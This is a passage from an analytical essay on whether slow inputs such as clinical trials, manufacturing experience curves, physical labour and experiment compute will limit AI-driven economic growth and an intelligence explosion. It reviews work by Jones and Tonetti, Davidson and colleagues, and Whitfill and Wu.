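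No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis drug, which beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a head-to-head trial (Gardner 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug.

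So far AI has not made drug development cheaper overall. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* suggests that AI is probably adding to the cost of each drug, because companies are paying for the technology before they see much benefit.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have started to change the parts of the trial and approval process they control. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on how companies can use AI to support applications, and international regulators agreed on new standards for running trials that let companies match the amount of checking to the risk. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for selected drugs, which it aims to review in one to two months. Its leaders said in February 2026 that approval would normally require one large trial with supporting evidence, instead of two.

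Britain's new trial rules, which took effect in April 2026, combine the regulator's approval with the ethics review. The government had also set a target of cutting the time to set up a trial from about 250 days to 150. Roland reports that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer and published a plan for using AI in its own work.

These changes are too recent to affect the ten-year figure, and some may matter less than they seem to. Cutting a review from 12 months to two would shorten a ten-year programme by about 8%. The two-trial standard already had many exceptions. Of the 59 drugs in the older set of approvals that AJMC describes, only 16 had a standard review and at least two trials.

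### A fixed limit or one made by rules

Epoch AI treats trials as close to a fixed limit in the short run. In 2025 it argued that any drug approved by 2030 was already in development, and that AI was unlikely to contribute to approved products by then "within the current regulatory framework". If zasocitinib is approved by 2030, that would count against the second claim for those who accept it as an AI drug, but not against the first.

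Thomas Moore, who studied the cost of trials that led to drug approvals, defends the present requirements. In an interview reproduced in Journal for Clinical Studies, he calls the cost "the price of evidence" and argues that looser requirements would save little and could lose a lot. Any savings would also have to cover the cost of giving patients drugs that don't work.

People who blame regulation for rising trial costs point to the administrative work around collecting evidence. *Design and rationale for an empirical investigation of the resource use*, a plan for studying trial costs in Switzerland, Britain and Germany, attributes part of the increase to regulations that added complexity and paperwork. RECOVERY supports this view. Its organisers removed most of the paperwork but still randomised patients and counted deaths, so simplifying a trial need not weaken its evidence.

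The two positions conflict less once paperwork and serial time are separated. Most of the set-up, some of the recruitment and nearly all the gaps between trials depend on rules, money and organisation. The time trials would still take without these delays varies by disease. An antibiotic trial can produce a result within weeks. Large trials of Alzheimer's drugs typically follow each patient for 18 months, so a phase II and a phase III trial of that length, run one after the other, would take three years even if the paperwork were instant and every patient joined on the first day.

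## Checking whether a slow curve can be made faster

An input that has improved slowly for decades may improve faster once automated research makes it more valuable. Companies will order more of the inputs they are short of, and cheap cognitive labour can help engineers redesign them. Manufacturers might lower their cost by making more units or by learning more from each one. Buyers might also find a way to do without the input.

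### Making more units

Under Wright's law, tenfold growth in cumulative production lowers unit cost by 16% at a learning rate of 5%, by 30% at 10%, and by 52% at 20%. A tenfold jump in yearly output takes time to raise cumulative production tenfold, because the total includes everything the industry has already made. If output has always grown by 10% a year, cumulative production is about 11 times current yearly output. It would grow tenfold in 24 years at the old pace, or in ten years if output jumped tenfold now and then stayed level.

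| Learning rate | Fall in cost over ten years if output keeps growing by 10% a year | Fall in cost over ten years if output jumps tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 16% |
| 10% | 13% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% | 52% |

Most of the benefit comes early. After the jump, the first doubling of cumulative production takes 13 months, the second more than two years and the third more than four. At a learning rate of 5%, the input's cost is still 84% of the original after a decade, even with this boom.

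### Evidence from the Second World War

These figures assume that making more units lowers the cost, which is hard to show when production grows smoothly and lower prices increase sales. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reduces both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces bought what the war required. Price was one of the official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the criteria of March 1942 put speed of delivery first and left price out. Production rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production tracked time less closely than usual.

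The study adds a term for time to Wright's law:

c = c₀ · z^(−α) · e^(−at)

Here z is cumulative production, t is time in months, and a is the monthly rate at which the cost would have fallen without new experience. Lafond and colleagues fitted this equation to three datasets. The learning rates in the table are converted from their estimates of α.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to experience | Share due to time |
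|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products at two dates | 7% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices for seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and the version that preceded its journal publication both conclude that experience and time mattered about equally in lowering costs. One of the data series, for a Ford armoured car, shows the effect of experience clearly. Output peaked at 400 cars a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

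The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared. They also had to estimate factories' output before the war, but plausible changes to those estimates never raised the share due to time above about 70%.

If experience caused only half of an input's past improvement, a boom would help less than the first table suggests. At a measured learning rate of 20%, a tenfold jump in output would lower the cost by 41% over ten years instead of 52%. At 5%, the cost would fall by 11% instead of 16%. The improvement due to time could also speed up, because it includes knowledge that spreads from other industries, and automated research may produce more of that knowledge.

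*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) addresses a remaining problem with wartime data, which is that the military gave aircraft orders to the plants it expected to deliver quickly, and those plants might have improved anyway. The paper therefore predicts demand at each plant from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, because strategy determined how many bombers the country needed. An extra 1% of demand still raised productivity by about a third of a percent.

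The gains were concentrated in plants already running near capacity, whose productivity grew 60% to 100% more than that of other plants in the year after a rise in demand. The plants near capacity gave more work to subcontractors, limited absenteeism and were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with production lines. Rising demand may therefore raise productivity more when an input's factories are already full.

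Higher output can also lower average cost without any learning. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds that the costs of US electricity utilities rise less than proportionately with demand, as one would expect if they spread the cost of their equipment over more sales. These savings disappear if demand falls, while experience mostly remains. In the wartime data, the current level of output made almost no difference once Lafond and colleagues had accounted for experience.

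### Learning more from each unit

In 2025, a reader of Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion and one of its authors debated whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would change the learning rate itself. The reader expected superintelligence to halve costs with fewer doublings of production, because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice.

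The author expected a one-time gain instead. If superintelligence learned ten times as much from each unit, factories would reach any given cost after making a tenth as many units, but each further halving of the cost would still take the same number of doublings of total production. For example, if a robot population directed by human-level intelligence would start doubling every month at 100 billion robots, one directed by superintelligence would do so at 10 billion.

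The reader asked whether the same would be true in reverse. If rich parents paid a group of ten-year-olds to make robots, would the children match Tesla's price and quality once they had made ten times as many? The author thought they would get stuck at a very high price or never make a working robot. The reader also predicted that car companies would have experience curves with different slopes.

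The author replied that companies' learning curves could have different slopes for a while because companies start with different technology or learn different amounts from each car. But the author saw no reason for superintelligence to have a permanently steeper curve, which would require its advantage over people to keep growing, for example from learning ten times as much from each unit at first to more than a thousand times as much later.

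For example, suppose superintelligence raises a learning rate from 20% to 36%, which doubles α. After tenfold growth in production, it has cut the cost as much as people would have after hundredfold growth, so people would need 10 times as much production to reach the same cost. After thousandfold growth, people would need millionfold growth to match it, or 1,000 times as much production.

The reader answered that such ratios are common when one side can use reasoning instead of trial and error. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first try, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The ratio also becomes extreme when people stop improving. The reader guessed that the effort needed to gather a given amount of firewood stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, however much people gathered, until machines took over logging.

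The author agreed that costs level off as a technology nears its limits, and that research then has to find a new technology. But if people got stuck and superintelligence did not, superintelligence would be continuing along the same curve. The author conceded that the slope could change if improvement slows because people get worse at handling complex products. The more usual explanation is that complex products take more work to improve, which would slow superintelligence too. The author also accepted that superintelligence might discover something as useful as the scientific method and learn 10,000 times as much as people from each unit. If that gain came gradually, it would look like a steeper curve. The reader ended up expecting some combination of steeper curves and several one-time gains.

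Neither had data that could settle the question, but the answer matters little for a single tenfold expansion. At a learning rate of 20%, a one-time tenfold gain and a doubling of α both lower the cost by about 77% by the time production has grown tenfold. After thousandfold growth, the cost has fallen by 95% with the one-time gain and by 99% with the doubled α, so the product costs less than a quarter as much with the doubled α.

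Lafond and colleagues cite some evidence that learning rates depend on who is in charge. Searle found in 1945 that the rate at which shipbuilding costs fell varied more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. This gives some support to the idea that a slow curve can be made faster, though we can't tell from a few years of wartime production whether such differences last.

In McNerney and colleagues' trial-and-error model of design, AI that tries ten times as many redesigns for each unit made would produce a one-time gain, while AI that changes the product so that its parts no longer depend on each other would steepen the curve. When AI helps to improve an input, it is therefore worth checking whether it is testing more versions of the old design or simplifying the design.

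### Replacing the slow input

Sometimes it is easier to avoid a slow input than to improve it. Solar power, for example, avoids most of the installation work that has kept wind farms from getting much cheaper. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, wind was more than ten times cheaper than solar in 1980, but by 2022 it cost more, averaging $112 per megawatt-hour across countries compared with $97 for solar. They expect solar to be about five times cheaper by 2050. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so they can't replace wind turbines everywhere without storage, but batteries are also getting cheaper quickly.

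Solar power took decades to catch up with wind power on cost. Its investment cost has fallen by about 12% a year, compared with about 3% for wind, and at those rates it takes roughly 25 years to close a tenfold gap. DNA sequencing changed much faster because laboratories could switch to a new kind of machine within a few years.

Simulation can also replace some physical tests. Suppose a physical test costs $100 and a simulated one costs $1. Testing 100 designs physically costs $10,000, while simulating all of them and physically testing the best ten costs $1,100. Making the simulation free would save only another $100, because the ten physical tests account for the other $1,000. If the simulation predicts poorly, as Scannell argues many laboratory models of disease do, the team may discard the best design without knowing.

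### Limits on speed

Some waits stay the same no matter how much companies spend. Most of the 17 weeks between the start of Pfizer's large COVID-19 vaccine trial and its application for authorisation were serial time. Another reader of Forethought's essay estimated that a new mine takes more than ten years of exploration and study, almost two years of planning and permits, and two and a half years of construction.

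A third reader pointed out that today's solar panels need one to four years to generate the energy it takes to make them. Factories powered only by their own solar panels could not double faster than that. Others replied that the limit applies only to current panels, since some plants can double in a day or two.

Building can go faster in an emergency. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 military aircraft for the whole war, which some economists thought the country could not meet. American factories made about twice that number in 1944 alone, according to Ilzetzki. Even so, the build-up took about four years.

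*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) models a similar build-up for an economy in which AI can do all human work. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used official tables of what each US industry buys from the others. In the model, output doubles in well under two years once production is fully automated, even allowing for construction delays. But getting to that point takes several years, and electricity generation needs about four years for its first doubling. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would compete for the same machines and construction workers.

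Building quickly is also expensive. Suppose factories account for 20% of a product's cost when their owners spread the expense over ten years. If the owners expect a boom to last only two years, they have to recover the expense five times as fast, and the product costs 80% more. If cumulative production then grows tenfold and learning lowers every part of the cost equally, the product is 14% cheaper than before the boom at a learning rate of 20%, but 27% more expensive at a learning rate of 10%.

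### Signs that a curve is about to break

A price series gives little warning of a break in its trend, because a new method does not affect the average until people use it. The best early sign is a rival that is still too expensive but improving much faster, as solar power was in 1980. The rival's rate of improvement and the size of the price gap give a rough date for when it will take over, assuming it does the same job.

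How far new orders move an industry along its experience curve depends on their size relative to everything it has ever made. Suppose transformer output had grown by 2% a year over the long run, and all makers then matched Siemens Energy's plan to make 50% more by 2030. The industry would already have made about 51 years' worth of its current output, so doubling that total would take 34 years even at the higher rate. The expansion could ease the shortage but would hardly move transformers along their experience curve. A young industry such as humanoid robotics can double its cumulative production in a year or two.

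When an input is limited by time rather than price, the room for improvement is the difference between how long it takes now and the shortest time physically possible. A 20-day round of experiments built around a 20-hour reaction has a lot of room, while an Alzheimer's trial that has to follow each patient for 18 months has much less.

A large fall in price in a single year is often noise. If an input gets 3% cheaper a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a fall of up to 13% is within two standard deviations of the trend. The end of a shortage can also look like a break in the trend. For example, if gas turbine prices returned to their level before the recent 50% rise, they would fall by a third without any improvement in how companies make turbines.

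## Working out how much a slow input limits growth

An input that stays slow despite extra orders and better engineering does little to limit growth if researchers can easily use something else instead. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input gets 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is 1, each input's share of spending stays the same as prices change. When σ is below 1, the increase in use is too small to offset the lower price, so the other input takes a growing share of spending, as the concerts did in Baumol's economy.

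### The weak-link formula

Suppose a research project uses two inputs, one that improves fast, such as thinking, and one that improves slowly, such as experiments. If σ is constant, output is

Y = [s · F^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1−s) · S^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

Y is output, F is the amount of the fast input and S is the amount of the slow input, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The fast input's share of total cost today is s, and the slow input's share is 1−s. When σ is below 1, the exponent −(1−σ)/σ is negative, so the fast input's term shrinks towards zero as F grows, while the slow input's term doesn't depend on F. The outer exponent turns the sum back into an amount of output. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(s/F + (1−s)/S).

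The formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output. It also assumes that cost shares reflect how much each input contributes, which is untrue of, for example, electrical transformers during a shortage.

### When the fast input becomes free

If thinking becomes free and unlimited while the amount of the slow input stays fixed, thinking's term disappears from the production function. Output then rises to (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its old level, where s is thinking's initial cost share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. With equal cost shares, output doubles at σ = 0.5 and rises to 16 times its old level at σ = 0.8.

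If the project can buy more experiments at a constant price, it can put the money it once spent on thinking into experiments. This doubles its budget for experiments, so it runs twice as many, and the limits double to 4 and 32 times. The general formula for this case is (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Suppose each unit of the slow input also does 5% more work every year. After ten years it does 1.63 times as much, so every limit is 1.63 times as high.

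| σ | Slow input fixed | More can be bought | Fixed, after ten years at 5% | More can be bought, after ten years at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 26 | 52 |

Once thinking is free, output grows only as fast as the slow input improves, so all three rows then grow at 5% a year.

Most real inputs fall between the two cases, because suppliers can expand but not quickly or cheaply. If supply can't grow at all, buyers bid up the price. In the example, the slow input's price rises 4-fold relative to the price of output at σ = 0.5 and 32-fold at σ = 0.8. A sharp rise in an input's price is therefore a sign that it has become a bottleneck, and it gives suppliers a strong reason to expand.

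### How quickly output approaches the limit

Thinking is getting cheaper quickly but is not free, so the next table shows how much output rises when the project has 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much thinking and the same amount of the slow input.

| σ | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |

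If thinking gets 4.6 times cheaper each year, as it does for a company running its own models, a constant budget buys 1,000 times as much after four and a half years. At σ = 0.5, output makes most of its gain in the first year and a half and then almost stops growing. At σ = 0.8, output keeps rising for many years, and a thousandfold increase in thinking gets it only halfway to its limit. A forecast for the next five years should use the middle of this table, because when σ is high, output will still be far from its limit at the end of that period.

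Ten times as much thinking, with the slow input fixed, also lowers thinking's share of cost from 50% to 9% at σ = 0.5 and to 36% at σ = 0.8. As a rough test, if an input gets much cheaper and its share of spending falls, σ is probably below 1. DNA sequencing came close to keeping its share. Its cost collapsed between 2007 and 2011, but the US genome institute's sequencing budget fell by only 11%. The institute set that budget itself, though, so the case is weak evidence about σ.

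We can apply the formula to real cost shares from clinical trials. In Eli Lilly's 2010 cost model, trials make up 63% of the direct cost of an approved drug, counting failures. Suppose AI made everything else free, including the laboratory work, and the company spent the savings on more trials. If nothing can substitute for trials (σ = 0), it would get 1/0.63, or about 1.6 times as many drugs. If σ were 0.5, it would get 2.5 times as many. Here, a higher σ means that better thinking can reduce the number of trials each approval needs, for example by choosing molecules that fail less often. If the company could not find any more patients, it would get the same number of drugs as before at σ = 0 and 1.6 times as many at σ = 0.5.

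### Automating one task after another

The formula assumes that a slow input stays slow, but over decades machines take over tasks that people used to do, so some slow inputs become fast ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models AI as a continuation of this process, limited by the Baumol effect. The model gives each task a fixed productivity and takes the pace of automation as given.

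Automation raises output per worker because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which are the ones holding back the rest. If firms automate a steady fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker eventually grows by about x/(1−σ) a year. At x = 2% and σ = 0.3, that is 2.9%. Growth can therefore stay steady for a long time while the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. Growth can also explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

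Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measure how this worked in the United States and then project it forward. To show how much weak links can limit growth, they use the example of software, which is about 2% of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by about 1% at σ = 0.3. If AI did half of all paid work, which makes up a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 19% at σ = 0.3 (the paper gives 18%).

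In that calculation, the replaced workers stay idle. If they could all do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, GDP would rise by nearly 80%. The real figure probably lies between the two, because an accountant can learn to wire a house, but it takes time.

### Measuring past automation

To measure the contribution of automation to past growth, Jones and Tonetti worked in four steps, shown here for US private business from 1950 to 2023:

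1. They set σ between tasks at 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines find values from about 0.3 to 0.7, and these should be higher than σ between tasks, because firms can also automate.
2. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list the essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.
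3. They divided 1.7% by 1−σ, which gives 2.4% a year as the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. The productivity of labour, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. That leaves about −0.1% for improvement in people's own work and everything else.
4. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and machines can't explain, grew by 1.2% a year. Machines must account for all of it. They earned about 35% of income, so they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their own tasks.

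The 3.6-point gap is a minimum if firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. In the other five industries, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computers. Jones and Tonetti also calculated that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared if firms had used ever-better machines only on the tasks already automated in 1950.

In this framework, switching a task to machines adds nothing by itself, because firms switch when a machine costs the same as a worker. The gain comes only later, as the machine keeps improving while the worker doesn't.

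The gap depends heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If firms automated tasks at only half the estimated rate, the gap for private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the gap for software would become negative. The choice of σ matters less. The gap for private business is 2.2 points at σ = 0.1 and 6.2 at σ = 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti also have evidence for a low σ that does not rely on the tool, from computers' share of US business income. That share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. By the test above, this points to σ below 1. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026, since published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives) makes the same point with transistors. People have 100 million times as many on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still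 has to decide what to compute.

### Two projections

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which new ideas improve both machines and people, and machines improve faster. Research uses the same mixture of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. People's productivity at their own tasks grows by 0.5% a year.

When the model uses numbers based on private business, growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. When it uses numbers based on the computer industry, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

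The explosion happens only if machines eventually take over the last essential tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in both projections eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow projection, nobody could tell whether machines will take over that last 3% for the next 75 years, because those tasks affect growth only when automation reaches them.

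Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for whether growth explodes:

Φ ≈ [people's productivity growth + x/(1−σ)] / total economic growth

Growth becomes explosive if Φ is above 1. The slow projection has Φ = (0.5 + 2.4)/3, just under 1, and the fast one has Φ of about 2. Changing only σ to 0.4 in the slow projection would raise Φ to about 1.1, and growth would eventually explode, although it would probably speed up slowly for decades first. With σ = 0.2, Φ would be under 0.9. An error of 0.1 in σ is well within the range of published estimates, so we can't use this model to determine whether growth eventually explodes.

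The results have also changed between versions. In the February 2026 abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), machines improved at least 5 points a year faster than people. The March version lowered this to 3. A summary of the pair's February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The fast projection got faster. In slides Jones presented in May, it is called "Moore's Law Everywhere" and reaches 13% growth by 2040. The slow projection barely changed. The paper's first page still warns that the numbers may change.

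### Objections to Jones and Tonetti

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in the model is specific to AI. One objection is that ideas in the model improve every task by a fixed rule, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever task is holding them back. The price rises calculated above suggest that they would have good reason to. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee a quick response. For example, buyers are waiting years for gas turbines.

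Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI in particular. It counts a better algorithm for training AI and a better tractor as the same kind of progress. This seems the most serious problem with using the model to judge an intelligence explosion, since the question is whether one kind of idea can advance faster than the others.

Coey also suggests modeling AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population, and allowing people and machines to do a task together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine either takes over a task or doesn't help with it at all. If AI makes an electrician twice as fast without replacing the electrician, a weak link gets stronger, but the model doesn't include that improvement. Finally, Coey doubts that relationships measured over the last forty years will hold, because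 AI could make research more productive. Coey admits that listing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

In a July 2026 post, the blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts most of the framework but disagrees about timing. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they expect robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom or caring for a patient with dementia at night. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress.

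σ still matters once people no longer limit growth, though the blogger argues otherwise. The formula applies to any slow input, and the blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030. But the slowest essential input would then improve at a different rate. People improve by perhaps half a percent a year at their own tasks, while electricity for AI data centres is growing by about 25% a year, so an economy limited by electricity could grow far faster than one limited by people.

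There is little firm evidence about when physical work stops being a weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which computers could do a set of thinking tasks after about 12 years and a set of physical tasks only after 92. But the calculation uses 10²² operations per year for the world's AI computing capacity, when the figure should be 10²² per second. With that corrected and the other assumptions unchanged, computers could do the physical tasks after about six years. Those assumptions are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

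Jones and Tonetti don't appear to have answered either critic directly. Jones's February slides showed only the slow projection, and the fast one was in the version dated 18 days after Coey's essay. The fast projection partly meets the complaint about relying on history, but it still treats all ideas alike. Jones's May slides also end with a concession that the critics might accept. Jones predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and adds that a change that takes 30 years instead of five can be just as large in the end. Jones also expects the harms to arrive sooner than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, while output needs every link to be strong.

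### Sectors that improve each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate the kinds of research that Jones and Tonetti combine. Their economy has several research sectors, including software and hardware, and progress in one makes the others more productive. Better chips can run more AI researchers to improve algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers to design new chips. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

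A simplified calculation with two sectors shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI research labour doubles, and AI does all software research and 5% of chip research.

- Software improves by 0.8 doublings, using the low end of the range that Forethought took from Epoch AI.
- Chip research effort rises by only 0.05 doublings, but each doubling of effort has historically brought about five doublings in transistors. Chips therefore improve by 0.25 doublings.
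- Both improvements add to the amount of AI research labour, so the original doubling leads to 1.05 more.

Software alone would not sustain an explosion here, because 0.8 is below 1, but a small contribution from chips is enough to raise the total above 1. Davidson and colleagues find something similar in a simulation that also includes the economic loop, in which fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, produces a singularity within six years.

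The calculation assumes that AI's share of chip research stays at 5% as AI labour grows, which is true only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, ten times as much AI labour would reduce that share to about 0.5%, because people and machines would then account for nearly all of the cost of chip research. The chip loop would add less than 0.03 doublings, and the total would fall back below 1. AI could make up the loss by taking over more tasks, which is why Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

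The six years also begin only once software research is fully automated, which no company has achieved yet. The calculation ignores the time manufacturers need to turn a chip design into working chips, which delays the chip loop by years even if the loop is eventually strong enough.

Different starting assumptions therefore explain much of the gap between six years and 2060. Jones and Tonetti let automation spread at rates measured in the past, while Davidson and colleagues assume that one kind of research is already fully automated. Neither model tests its assumption about the speed of automation.

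Cunningham and colleagues build on the network model and try to measure its loops using elasticities, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI finds new algorithms 0.8% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.4. They add the direct effect of past progress on new progress to the loop's strength. Diminishing returns usually keep this direct effect well below 1. If the total is above 1, progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

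They call this self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Acceleration can start and then stop, because the elasticities fall when an input runs short. If an AI company gets far more AI labour but no more chips for experiments, more capable AI does less to improve algorithms, which weakens the whole loop.

They roughly estimate that a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to sustain the acceleration. They estimate from reports of how much faster AI has made engineers that each one-point gain since coding agents appeared has raised research productivity by only about 9%. That isn't enough yet, but they say the productivity gain per point has been growing. Their September paper came out before METR's assessment that progress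 at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so 9% may already be too low. However, Tadepalli argues that extra computing power explains more than half of that speed-up, which weakens the case for a higher figure.

Averages like these treat AI as an amount of one kind of labour, but many weak researchers may not be able to replace one strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper finds this implausible and separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability. Gains in efficiency let the same chips supply more AI labour for tasks that AI can already do, much as population growth supplies more people. Gains in capability add to the tasks that AI can do.

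In the weak-link formula, efficiency gains increase F, which helps less and less as F grows. Capability gains move tasks from the slow side to the fast side, which raises the limit. At σ = 0.5, if more of the slow input is available at a constant price, increasing the fast share from 50% to 75% raises the limit from 4 times to 16 times. A tenfold fall in the price of running today's models would not change the limit, so the plausibility of an explosion forecast depends partly on which of the two kinds of progress it relies on.

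## Testing whether compute limits AI research

When AI is used to improve AI, cognitive labour grows quickly, and experiment compute is the main input that grows slowly. If companies can replace experiments with better thinking, cheap AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal on a fixed stock of chips. If they can't, those researchers would soon be waiting for experiment results. Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive labour and compute, and the main attempt to measure it gave two opposite results.

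### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined people and compute from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A company that keeps its costs down uses more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of its response reveals σ:

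ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per person, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

This method gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, adding more thinking keeps speeding up research even if the number of chips never grows.

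The calculation treats all research compute alike, but researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated it, replacing research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

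The same history can produce both results. Suppose wages stay level, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Then σ is 2 if it is calculated from the amount of computing power used. But if the company's largest models also grew 1,000-fold, a frontier-sized experiment costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. Then σ is 0.5 if it is calculated from the number of frontier-sized experiments.

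Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if raw compute were all that mattered, adding model size to the calculation should not have changed the estimate.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Companies rarely publish it, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year, which implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, because the calculation uses only changes. But a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and the frontier version is supposed to measure that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that their frontier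 estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

The staff figures also include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements. Companies may have bought more compute because investors gave them more money while chips were getting cheaper, which would make σ look higher than it is.

### Why the size of experiments matters

Whitfill and Wu also work out what each value of σ would mean for a software intelligence explosion. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

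dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms. F is research effort, which combines research compute K and cognitive labour L using the weak-link formula. φ measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant. K stays fixed, while L grows with A because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

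If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is above 1, which they think is possible. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and explosive growth requires φ above 1. They find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause explosive growth.

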